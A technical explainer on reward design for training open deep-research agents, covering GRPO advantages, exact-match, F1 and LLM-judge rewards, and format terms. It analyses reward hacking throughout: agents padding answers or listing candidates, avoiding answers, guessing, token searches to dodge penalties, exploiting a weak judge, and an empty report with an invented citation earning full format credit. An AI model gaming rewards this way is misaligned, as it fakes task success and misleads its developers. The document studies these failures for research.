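# Reward design in open deep-research agent training recipes, 2025–2026

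## What does the reward do in training a deep-research agent?

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and reasons over many steps before it gives an answer or writes a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity run closed versions. Since early 2025, companies and universities, many of them in China and the United States, have published recipes for training these agents, often with the model weights and sometimes with the data and code.

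Most of these recipes end in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training updates the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is the only information the model gets during this stage about what its designers wanted, so any improvement in a quality the reward doesn't measure is accidental.

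### One question, start to finish

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example of the questions that such agents train on: who was the architect of the house in which the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* spent decades? An agent might start by writing out its reasoning that the author is J. D. Salinger, who lived for more than fifty years in Cornish, New Hampshire, so it needs to find the house there. It then writes a search query. Software around the model detects the query, stops the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model continues from. The model reasons again and might open a page that describes the house without naming an architect, so it writes another query. The attempt ends when the model writes a name as its final answer. The whole record, from the first reasoning to the answer, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

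*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out this loop as an algorithm. The model generates tokens (words or pieces of words) until it closes a search query, closes an answer or ends its text. After a query, the software retrieves passages and inserts them between their own markers. If the model has produced neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a short line telling it to rethink. The loop continues until the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on actions. The retrieved passages stay in the trajectory, but *Search-R1* leaves them out of the training loss, so the update acts only on words the model wrote.

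Later agents run the same loop for more steps. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch has five tools (web search, a page reader, a Python interpreter, Google Scholar and a file parser), and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a limit of 128 tool calls per question in evaluation. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts with hundreds of calls. These produce more text than the model can hold at once, so the software periodically condenses the history into a summary, and the model continues from that.

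Pang and colleagues give every part of a rollout the same final reward, however long the rollout is. Training therefore reinforces a pointless search in a successful rollout as much as the search that found the answer, and it discourages a clever search in a failed rollout along with everything else. It can separate useful steps from useless ones only by comparing many rollouts.

### From questions to reinforcement learning

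The usual recipe has three stages: question synthesis, a cold start and reinforcement learning.

Developers synthesize questions because the web contains few ready-made research questions with known answers, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. The Tongyi team builds a graph of linked facts by walking at random from one entity to the next, samples part of the graph, drafts a question from it, and then makes the question vaguer, for instance by merging entities with similar attributes. Pang and colleagues start from an obscure target and collect clues that each fit many candidates but jointly fit only one. One agent then looks for a different entity that also satisfies the question, and a strong model must solve the question from scratch and reach the intended answer. These checks protect the reward, because if a question has two right answers and the answer key lists only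 one, training penalizes the model for finding the other.

The cold start is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories. A stronger model usually writes the examples, and the developers keep only those that pass a filter, a practice known as rejection sampling. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used examples from OpenAI's GPT-5 and discarded those that broke the expected format or, for questions with a known answer, got it wrong, which left about 16,000. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei, describes a fairly modest role for this stage, which is to teach the model to call tools correctly and take steps in a sensible order.

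Reinforcement learning can work without example trajectories. According to Li and colleagues, it needs only a question, a reference answer, a reliable way to compare the agent's answer with the reference, and an environment in which the tools work.

The sequence varies by project. Search-R1 uses a prompt template instead of a cold start. Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST add a mid-training stage on agent-like text before the cold start. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) stops after supervised fine-tuning, so it never computes a reinforcement-learning reward.

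The cold start, which is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, often raises scores more than the reward does. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of deliberately hard-to-find facts, Pang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% at the start, 55.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 61.6% after reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues report averages of 31.9, 53.9 and 65.6 at the same three points on four long-report benchmarks. In QUEST, reinforcement learning substantially improved report writing but slightly lowered scores on two question-answering benchmarks. The Tongyi team concluded from its own experiments that good data and a stable environment matter more to reinforcement learning than the choice of algorithm.

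### How a reward becomes an update

Most of the recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. An older method, PPO, trains an extra component to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each attempt with the prediction. GRPO drops the predictor. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and compares each attempt with the group's average. The difference is the advantage, and it comes in two common versions, where R is the reward of one attempt, μ the group mean, σ the group's standard deviation and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

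- without division: A = R − μ
- with division: A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

The Tongyi report leaves out the division, while Xie and colleagues include it. In both cases, the advantage weights every token the model wrote in that attempt. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how much any single update can gain from the change.

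Suppose the model attempts the Salinger question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. Without division, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so division turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. (The Tongyi team also mentions a leave-one-out refinement, which compares each attempt with the other seven only. That gives +0.86 and −0.29, the undivided figures stretched by a seventh.)

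Within this group, dividing by the standard deviation only changes the size of the step, but across questions it changes how much each success counts. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +0.875 without division and +2.65 with it. If four succeed, each gets +0.5 without division and +1 with it. A lone success therefore counts 1.75 times as much as one of four without division, and 2.65 times as much with it. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

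Division also cancels the scale of the reward, so a small bonus can count as much as the main reward on questions the model cannot yet answer. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, but one receives 0.1 for tidy formatting. Without division, its advantage is 0.09. With division, it is 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

Li and colleagues define deep-research systems by two possible outputs: a concise answer to an objective question, or a structured report with citations for an open one. The Salinger question has an answer key, so the reward can be based on exact match (identical text), F1 (word overlap), or the verdict of an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output during training. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) uses an LLM judge and gives a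 reward of 1 if the judge finds that the final answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that run too long or never produce a valid answer also get 0. Rewards based on a known correct answer are called verifiable rewards.

A request for an overview of treatments for a rare disease has no answer key, and two good reports might have hardly a sentence in common. Designers instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to that question. An LLM judge scores the report on each criterion, and the scores, combined by weight, become the reward.

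The boundary between objective questions and the rest is less clear than this suggests. Xie and colleagues classify questions with several valid answers as objective, as long as outside evidence can settle whether each answer is right, and score them with a tree of small checks that gives partial credit. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line in evaluation. For short answers, evaluators mostly check retrieval and exact matches, while for reports they check factual accuracy, citations, structure and coverage.

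Agents seem to do better on the type of task they trained on. On the four report benchmarks of Shao and colleagues, Search-R1 and Tongyi DeepResearch, both trained with short-answer rewards, average 14.9 and 50.0, while DR Tulu, whose reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, averages 65.6. But on Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of objective tasks with cited answers, Xie and colleagues measured 1.6% for DR Tulu and 16.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch. The reward cannot fully explain these gaps. The agents also differ in size, base model and cold start, and the older ones lose points on one report benchmark because they output no citations. Some skill does transfer, since reinforcement learning on reports alone also raised DR Tulu's average on three short-answer sets from 58.0 to 61.3.

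### Reward hacking, instability and leakage

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, distinguishes the true objective, which developers have in mind but cannot observe, from the proxy reward, which they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. Nobody can measure the true quality of a long report very precisely, so for deep-research agents it is more practical to count any case where the measured reward goes up and the work gets no better. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a reward for precise citations encourages the model to copy retrieved text word for word, because a copied sentence always matches its source.

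The reward curve alone cannot reveal this, since it rises either way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which, every 20 training steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those in training. A large gap between their scores suggests that the model has learned to score well with the training judge in particular. The stronger judge is also a model, so the two may share weaknesses, which would not produce a gap.

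Papers often discuss reward exploitation alongside two other problems that need different fixes. One is training instability, where learning breaks down even though the model hasn't exploited the reward. The Tongyi team found in early experiments that learning from every failed rollout made training less stable and could end in collapse. The team kept the reward the same but excluded some failures from the update, such as rollouts that hit the length limit before giving an answer. Pang and colleagues saw BrowseComp accuracy fall from 55.5% to 47.0% under a standard GRPO variant, then rise to 61.6% once they had added history summaries and corrected how the update weights the pieces of a long rollout. *LexiHorizon* (2026) traces instability in long searches to context that runs out too early, interference from accumulated search results and weak incentives to keep exploring. Of these causes,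 only the weak incentives are clearly a matter of reward design.

The other problem is benchmark leakage, which inflates a finished agent's score. Pang and colleagues distinguish external leakage, where the agent finds the benchmark's answers online during the test, from internal leakage, where the model memorized them in training. They searched the trajectories of several open agents for external leakage, then blocked the known sources. Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent, had leaked trajectories on 11.2% of questions, and blocking the sources lowered its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had them on 2.1% of questions, and its accuracy fell by half a point. Pang and colleagues were auditing competitors, and for their own agent they report only the score with the sources blocked, not a leakage rate. To test for internal leakage, they gave models no search tool, and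 GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions. They attribute this partly to broad knowledge, so the 28% is at best an upper bound on memorized answers.

Wang and colleagues count benchmark overfitting as a form of reward hacking, which is reasonable if one treats a benchmark as another proxy. But anyone comparing reward designs needs to distinguish the two. The five points that Agents-A1 lost are nearly as many as Glasseek gained from its whole reinforcement-learning stage, so leakage could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better reward. If the agent trained on the open web and the training questions and answers were posted there, the two problems would merge, because the agent would be rewarded for looking up the answers.

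### The main projects

"Open" means different things in different projects. Xie and colleagues did not run the agent REDSearcher themselves because its promised weights were not yet public. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) lists a checkpoint for WebExplorer but no training code or data, while Pang and colleagues cite a question set that WebExplorer's developers put on Hugging Face. The entry for ASearcher follows Shao and colleagues, the entry for the three earlier Alibaba agents follows Li and colleagues, and the rest follow the projects' own statements.

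| Project | Group and country | Date | Task type in reinforcement learning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, University of Massachusetts Amherst, Google Cloud; US | 2025 | Short answers | Code, checkpoints |
| WebDancer, WebSailor, WebShaper | Alibaba; China | 2025 | Short answers | Question sets |
| ASearcher | Inclusion AI; China | 2025 | Short answers | Training code and data, checkpoint |
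| WebExplorer | HKUST and MiniMax; China | 2025 | Short answers | Checkpoint, question set |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Alibaba; China | 2025 | Short answers | Weights, agent framework, evaluation scripts |
| DR Tulu | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI and others; US | 2025, ICML 2026 | Reports | Models, data, code |
| QUEST | Ohio State University with Amazon; US | May 2026 | Both | Models, data, training scripts |
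| Glasseek | Authors at nine institutions | October 2026 | Short answers | Models, data, code |

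## How do recipes decide that a short answer is correct?

When a question has an answer key, the reward depends on how the software compares the agent's answer with the key. Exact match, F1 and an LLM judge can give the same answer very different scores.

### Exact match, F1 and the judge

Exact match is the strictest method. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is identical to any accepted answer after normalization, and 0 otherwise. *GRASP* (2026), a recipe for search agents, normalizes both strings by lowercasing them, removing "a", "an" and "the", stripping punctuation and collapsing extra spaces. "The Trojans." and "trojans" then count as the same answer, but "Trojans" and "the Trojan side" do not.

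F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let PN be the number of words in the agent's answer, RN the number in the key and IN the number they have in common:

- precision = IN / PN
- recall = IN / RN
- F1 = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Missing words lower recall, and extra words lower precision.

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, then returns a verdict. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to accept an answer if it "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the reference answer. *R1-Searcher* uses this judge only to evaluate the finished agent, but judges that supply a training reward work the same way.

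The question "Who is the author of the Gemma Doyle Trilogy?" from the PopQA benchmark shows the differences in a simple case. The reference answer is "Libba Bray". The table shows how four possible answers score with GRASP's normalization, and the last column gives the verdict a competent judge should reach.

| Answer | Exact match | Recall | F1 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libba Bray | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
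| The author of the Gemma Doyle Trilogy is the American novelist Libba Bray. | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Libba Bray, Holly Black or Cassandra Clare | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0, if the prompt requires a single answer |
| Libba Brown | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 ranks the last three answers in the wrong order. The wrong name scores highest because it is short and half of it matches, and the correct sentence scores lowest because it is long. Exact match gives all three zero. Only the judge can separate the correct sentence from the wrong name and the list, but its verdict on the list depends on the prompt. Song and colleagues' prompt doesn't mention lists.

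Recipes avoid some of these problems by limiting what the software scores. The prompt typically tells the agent to put a short answer, without explanation, between two markers, and the software ignores everything outside them.

### What the early recipes used

Search-R1 uses only exact match. Jin and colleagues rejected a neural reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and such a model adds computation and complexity.

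Most of the other early recipes use F1. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains on the live web and uses word-level F1, or −1 if the output breaks the required format. *ReSearch* (2025) also combines F1 with a format term. *R1-Searcher* (Song and colleagues) trains in two stages. The first, on 350 questions, rewards only correct formatting and searching at least once, whether or not the answer is correct. The second, on about 8,000 questions, drops the search reward and uses F1 with a format penalty. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 alone and replaces the search engine with a language model that writes the search results.

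Recipes that use a language model as the judge appeared in 2025. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare the answer with the key and return 0 or 1. WebExplorer uses DeepSeek-V3 for the same purpose, according to *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Tongyi DeepResearch also has a reward of 0 or 1.

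Comparing the finished agents doesn't show which rule is best, because they also differ in training questions, algorithm and search tool. Wan and colleagues retested several of them on ten benchmarks. Search-R1, which uses exact match, averaged 50.9%, ahead of R1-Searcher at 40.8% and ZeroSearch at 18.8%, but DeepResearcher reached 56.6% with F1. An agent's name also isn't always a reliable guide to its reward. Sun and colleagues used F1 for every reinforcement-learning method in their comparison, so their Search-R1 has a different reward from the original.

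### Longer answers and lists of candidates

Sun and colleagues switched from exact match to F1, which penalizes extra words, because of reward hacking. In preliminary experiments with exact match, the model often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct one.

This report is puzzling, because under strict exact match a single extra word reduces the reward from 1 to 0. The hack makes sense if the reward counted any answer containing the reference answer as correct. Song and colleagues use this looser test for evaluation and call it cover exact match. Sun and colleagues probably trained with a similar test, although they define exact match strictly for evaluation.

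Wu and colleagues describe a clearer case. They first used recall as the answer reward, and the model padded its answers, since extra words never lower recall. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

- reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(L / 8K), 0), 4)

L is the length of the answer and K is the length of the key. The penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the key, and each further doubling adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. If length is counted in words and the key has two, the agent can write 16 words without penalty, which is enough for eight two-word names. The model learned to list candidates within the limit, and Wu and colleagues switched to the judge. Their benchmark scores still use recall, so we can't tell from them whether any padding remains.

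F1 also penalizes lists, but an agent unsure which of several candidates is correct can still score higher by listing them all than by choosing one. Suppose every candidate is a two-word name and no two names share a word. A list of k names that includes the correct one scores 2 / (k + 1). If all k are equally likely, naming just one scores 1/k on average, which is always lower. With two candidates, the list scores 0.67 and a single name averages 0.50. With five, the scores are 0.33 and 0.20.

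Adding a second name to an answer raises the expected F1 whenever that name is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. If an agent puts 50% on one name and 30% on another, its expected F1 is 0.50 for naming only the first and 0.53 for naming both. Under strict exact match, a list of names scores zero, so the agent does best by giving only its most likely candidate.

The extraction step also needs protection. If an agent writes several marked answers, GRASP scores only the last. An agent that writes more than ten opening or closing answer markers can earn at most 0.25 for its answer. *GRASP* presents this cap as a safeguard and doesn't report any agent exploiting the markers.

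### Agents that stop answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare exact match and F1 most directly, in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They rebuilt Search-R1 with its original data and retriever and changed one part at a time. For the reward experiments, they used PPO, the older algorithm that predicts the expected reward, to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they tested on seven question-answering benchmarks.

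Training with F1 was less stable and gave worse results than training with exact match. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1% exact match after F1 training and 42.2% after exact-match training. The F1-trained model also had a lower average F1, at 0.471 against 0.496. At 3 billion parameters the gap nearly disappeared (28.8% against 29.7% exact match, and an F1 of 0.350 against 0.352), so the evidence against plain F1 comes mostly from the larger model.

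In the first 250 steps, before anything went wrong, answers were about 18% longer on average with F1 than with exact match. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, adopted F1 to shorten answers. The two findings are compatible if their exact match was the loose version. Loose matching never penalizes extra words, F1 penalizes them a little, and strict matching rejects any answer that contains them, so answers should be longest with loose matching and shortest with strict matching.

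The larger problem came later in training, when the total score dropped sharply because a smaller share of attempts gave any answer. Accuracy among the attempts that did answer stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward, which is zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. An agent that often fails therefore loses nothing by skipping the answer, which is easier than giving one.

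Their fix, called F1+, subtracts a small penalty for each missing action:

- reward = F1 − 0.1 if the agent never searched − 0.1 if it never answered

A wrong answer after a search still gets 0, but an attempt that searches and then gives no answer gets −0.1. With this change, training no longer collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.9% exact match and an F1 of 0.525, both better than with the exact-match reward. The smaller model gained more, rising to 32.1% exact match and an F1 of 0.400.

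The fix is better supported than the explanation. Exact match also gives zero for both wrong and missing answers, and it gives zero more often, so scoring them the same doesn't by itself explain why F1 was less stable. The main results don't include exact match with the same penalties, so the advantage of F1+ over exact match could come entirely from the penalties, in which case they might help exact match just as much.

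Some earlier recipes had a similar protection through a format penalty. DeepResearcher treats missing markers as a format error and gives a reward of −1, so an agent that never marks an answer scores lower than one that answers wrongly. ZeroSearch has no format term, so it lacks this protection.

### Replacing F1 with a judge

Wan and colleagues at Pokee AI tested whether a judge gives a better reward than F1. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct live web search and a page reader, and trained it with GRPO on questions from three public datasets. One version received F1 as its reward and the other received the verdict of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap model, with everything else the same. They ran each version three times and tested on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. The stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash decided which answers were correct.

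Wan and colleagues' learning curves show that the judge-trained agent did substantially better throughout training. Their headline improvement, from 61.4% to 71.1%, overstates the judge's contribution because it also includes the effects of a different training algorithm, better training questions and more tolerance for malformed tool calls during testing. The tolerance alone added 1.2 points.

They also looked for the errors that F1 makes, and found them in both directions:

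| Key | Agent's answer | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 | No |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | No |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | 1.00 | No |
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Second | 0 | Yes |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | Yes |

A few of these errors come from normalization and would be easy to fix. For example, the software apparently splits "56,000" in two, because deleting the comma would produce a perfect match. The errors in scoring wrong dates are harder to fix because most of the words in those dates are right.

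Such partial scores can reinforce a wrong answer as strongly as a correct one. Wan and colleagues' version of GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a wrong year that scores 0.67 while all other attempts score 0 gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would.

The cheap judge agreed with the stronger one on 1,148 of the 1,176 answers, or 97.6%. Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements and found that the cheap judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13. The cheap judge was too strict in 11 of its 15 errors and too lenient in 4. Lenient errors are more dangerous for training, because an agent can learn to produce more answers of the kind that the judge wrongly accepts.

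The test somewhat favors the judge-trained agent, because its training reward and test score came from two Gemini models that nearly always agree, while the other agent was trained on F1 and tested on a different measure. Two checks make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 of the test verdicts by hand and found strong agreement with their own judgments. They also trained an agent with GPT-5-Nano, a model from another company, as the judge, and saw no clear difference in performance.

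These results are consistent with those of Xu and colleagues. Both studies found plain F1 worse than the alternative each tried, but neither compared exact match with a judge, so it is unclear which of those two is better. Exact match takes almost no computation and is hard to game, but it would reject every correct answer in the table above.

### A judge without an answer key

A language model can easily compare two short strings, but judging is harder when there is no reference answer, as in training an agent to operate a browser. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent that works on live websites from screenshots, for example to find a product that meets several conditions. The judge reads the task, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. This is a good test of whether a small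 open model can replace a commercial judge, although the task isn't deep research in the strict sense.

Yang and colleagues first used GPT-4.1 to judge answers. A typical training run needed 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545. To avoid this, they collected 12,500 rollouts with GPT-4.1's verdicts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict. On 500 other rollouts, this smaller judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time.

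They then trained the same agent with each judge:

| Benchmark | Success with GPT-4.1 as judge | Success with the distilled judge |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepShop | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| Average | 68.4% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost equal, but only because a 5.2-point loss on WebVoyager and a 4.7-point gain on DeepShop offset each other. On this evidence, the distilled judge is a workable replacement, though it may make the agent better at different tasks.

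Distillation itself made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, as the judge, training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but benchmark success was much lower. The agent had learned to earn high rewards from the judge without completing the tasks.

Agreement with GPT-4.1 is also a weaker standard than agreement with people, since the distilled judge learns GPT-4.1's mistakes too. *Weblica* (2026), which also trains web agents with a judge, found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. A judge that disagrees with people on roughly one verdict in eight gives an agent far more errors to exploit than one that compares a name with an answer key.

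### Right answers reached by guessing

Even a perfect check against the answer key doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The reward in Jin and colleagues' formula depends only on the final answer and the key, so an agent that guesses the right name gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that confirms it by reading three sources.

If a question has four plausible answers, an agent that picks one at random will be right in about two of eight attempts. It then gets the same rewards and advantages as an agent that found the evidence twice and failed six times, so training reinforces answering without checking. Within a group, a correct guess gets the same advantage as the same answer found through careful research.

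A correctness reward also counts answers recalled without any search, like those GPT-5.5 gave on BrowseComp, as successful research. F1+ lowers the reward for a correct answer to 0.9 if the agent never searches, but the agent can avoid this penalty by running one irrelevant search.

Correctness rewards also favor guessing over admitting failure. An agent that says it could not find the answer gets 0, the same as for a wrong name, while a guess has some chance of scoring higher. A penalty for not answering adds to the incentive to guess. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report that DeepResearcher sometimes admitted it could not find a definite answer, but this observation comes from individual examples, and the F1 reward did not encourage the behavior. To reward the research itself, a recipe has to evaluate more than the final answer, for instance the chain of evidence that the agent cites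 for it.

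## Should correct formatting earn a reward?

Every recipe prescribes a format because software must find the query or answer in the model's text before it can run the search or check the answer. Wan and colleagues require each turn to contain reasoning in one pair of tags, followed by a tool call or an answer in another. If a tag is missing, the tool's name is wrong or the call is malformed, the attempt ends with a reward of 0, even if the agent was close to finding the answer.

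Formatting therefore affects the reward even in recipes with no separate term for it. Some recipes also reward or penalize it directly.

### Four designs

A common design adds a small bonus for correct formatting to the correctness score. Alibaba's WebDancer, for example, uses a weighted sum of the two, with most of the weight on correctness.

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, instead make correct formatting a condition for earning any reward. They built InfoSeek, a set of more than 50,000 synthetic questions, and trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on it. The reward is 1 if the format and the extracted answer are both correct, and 0 otherwise.

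Other recipes give a negative reward for a broken format, such as DeepResearcher's −1. OpenWebRL, the browser agent of Yang and colleagues, distinguishes two degrees of failure:

- −1 if repeated format errors end the attempt
- 0 if the attempt fails the format check in any other way
- the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, if the format is correct

Finally, Search-R1 and Wan and colleagues' main agent have no format term. The table compares the four designs. C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 for a correct format and 0 for a broken one. The bonus is 0.1, and the penalty applies to any format error.

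| Design | Formula | Right answer, correct format | Right answer, broken format | Wrong answer, correct format | Wrong answer, broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | C + 0.1 × F | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gate | C × F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | C if F = 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No term | C | 1 | 1, if the software can find the answer | 0 | 0 |

The gate and the design without a format term give different rewards only when a correct answer comes in a broken format. Wan and colleagues end an attempt at the first format error, so this case never arises and their agent in effect has a gate. Search-R1 instead lets the model try again after a malformed turn.

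### How a 0.1 bonus can count as much as a right answer

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small format bonus when every attempt is wrong. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, all wrong, and four earn a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05. The table compares this group with one in which four of eight attempts are correct and there is no bonus.

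| Group of eight attempts | Advantages with division by the standard deviation | Advantages with only the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, four wrong, no bonus | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| All wrong, four earn 0.1 for format | +1 and −1 | +0.05 and −0.05 |

With division, training reinforces a wrong answer in the right tags as strongly as it reinforces a correct answer in the other group. Without division, the effect is a tenth as large. (Wan and colleagues' version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. That turns +1 and −1 into about +0.94 and −0.94 in both groups.)

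Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, unless it is so tiny that it is comparable to ε, the constant that prevents division by zero.

The problem mostly disappears once some attempts are correct. Suppose two of the eight attempts are right and well formatted, three are wrong and well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted. With division by the standard deviation, the advantages for these three groups are +1.72, −0.47 and −0.68, respectively. Formatting makes a difference of about 0.22 between two wrong attempts, compared with 2 when every attempt was wrong.

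How much this matters therefore depends on how often the agent fails at every attempt. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the one Xia and colleagues trained, got more than nine in ten of InfoSeek's questions wrong when it had to reason without searching. A searching agent should do better, but early in training it may still fail at every attempt on many of them. When that happens, a gate produces no update, while a bonus produces updates based only on formatting.

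A filter for uninformative groups can miss this problem. Yang and colleagues discard groups in which all attempts earn the same reward, which normally removes questions that the agent always fails. With a format bonus, attempts that all fail can still earn different total rewards, so the group passes the filter. A recipe could avoid this by filtering on correctness scores alone.

Wan and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both the division by the standard deviation and a separate length adjustment. They found no clear improvement, but their main agent had no format bonus for the division to magnify, so the result is weak evidence about that problem.

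### Penalties and long attempts

When every answer in a group is wrong, penalizing bad formatting can have the same effect as rewarding good formatting. Yang and colleagues use groups of five attempts and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts give well-formatted wrong answers and repeated format errors end the fifth, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1. The advantages are +0.5 for each of the first four and −2 for the fifth. Replacing the penalty with a bonus of 0.1 for each well-formatted attempt would give the same advantages, because only the relative spacing of the rewards matters after division.

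The two designs differ when one attempt succeeds. The next table shows the advantages for a group with one success, three ordinary failures and one attempt that ended without an answer because of format errors.

| Design | Success | Ordinary failure | Broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bonus | +1.99 | −0.44 | −0.68 |
| Gate or no term | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| −1 penalty | +1.58 | 0 | −1.58 |

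With the penalty, training no longer discourages the three ordinary failures and it reinforces the success less, but it discourages the broken attempt three times as strongly as the gate does. This is reasonable if malformed actions are a major cause of failure, but a poor choice if the agent rarely makes them and mostly needs to get better at research.

A penalty can also make the expected reward for giving up higher than for continuing. Suppose an agent that continues has a 5% chance of finding the right answer and a 10% chance of ending in format errors. Its expected reward is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so it would do better to immediately submit a well-formatted wrong answer and get 0. With a gate, the expected reward for continuing is 0.05, and giving up still gets 0.

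Long attempts are more exposed to this problem because each turn is another chance for a format error. An agent that makes a format error on 2% of turns completes five turns without one about 90% of the time, but 30 turns only about 55% of the time. A gate that requires every turn to be correctly formatted also favors short attempts, though it never gives a reward below 0.

Yang and colleagues reduce the risk by giving a reward of −1 only for repeated errors. During training, their agent's attempts on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark shortened from an average of 14.0 steps to 8.9, while its success rate rose. Either the penalty or more efficient browsing may have contributed to the shortening, and the results don't separate their effects.

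Yang and colleagues also take care not to penalize the agent for failures in the surrounding system. If the judge times out or the browser infrastructure fails, they can exclude the attempt from the update. Their format rules also save money because the software calls the judge only for completed attempts with a final answer.

### A direct test of a small reward for answering

Wan and colleagues tested a small positive reward for attempts that ended with a wrong answer:

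- 1 for a correct answer
- a small positive reward for a wrong answer in the required format
- 0 for an attempt that ended without a valid answer

One paper found that a format reward had almost no effect on performance at any point in training. It concluded that format rewards are unnecessary, although many other recipes use them.

The result seems to conflict with the calculation above, because their algorithm at this point was GRPO with division. The most likely explanation is that the agent already submitted an answer in most attempts. The small reward matters in an all-wrong group only if some attempts end with an answer and others don't, so the new term would have had little effect.

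That would also reconcile the result with the success of F1+, since Xu and colleagues' agent had been answering less and less often, a problem that the penalty for missing answers could correct. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also used different algorithms and answer rewards.

Wan and colleagues started reinforcement learning without a cold start, but their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions. They also limited each attempt to ten turns. Their result is good evidence against a format reward for this kind of agent, but weaker evidence about a base model, which has had no instruction training, or an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

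### What DR Tulu's format term rewards

Reports need more formatting than short answers, since the software has to find the citations as well as the answer. Shao and colleagues give DR Tulu a format term with three parts:

- format term = 0.5 × A + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × Q

Here A is 1 if the output contains an answer between answer tags, C is 1 if it contains at least one tagged citation, and Q is 1 if it contains at least one valid search query. Each is 0 otherwise. The term checks only whether these elements are present, so an almost empty report can earn full marks:

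| Output | Format term |
|---|---|
| One search, then the word "Yes" in answer tags and citation tags, with an invented source | 1.0 |
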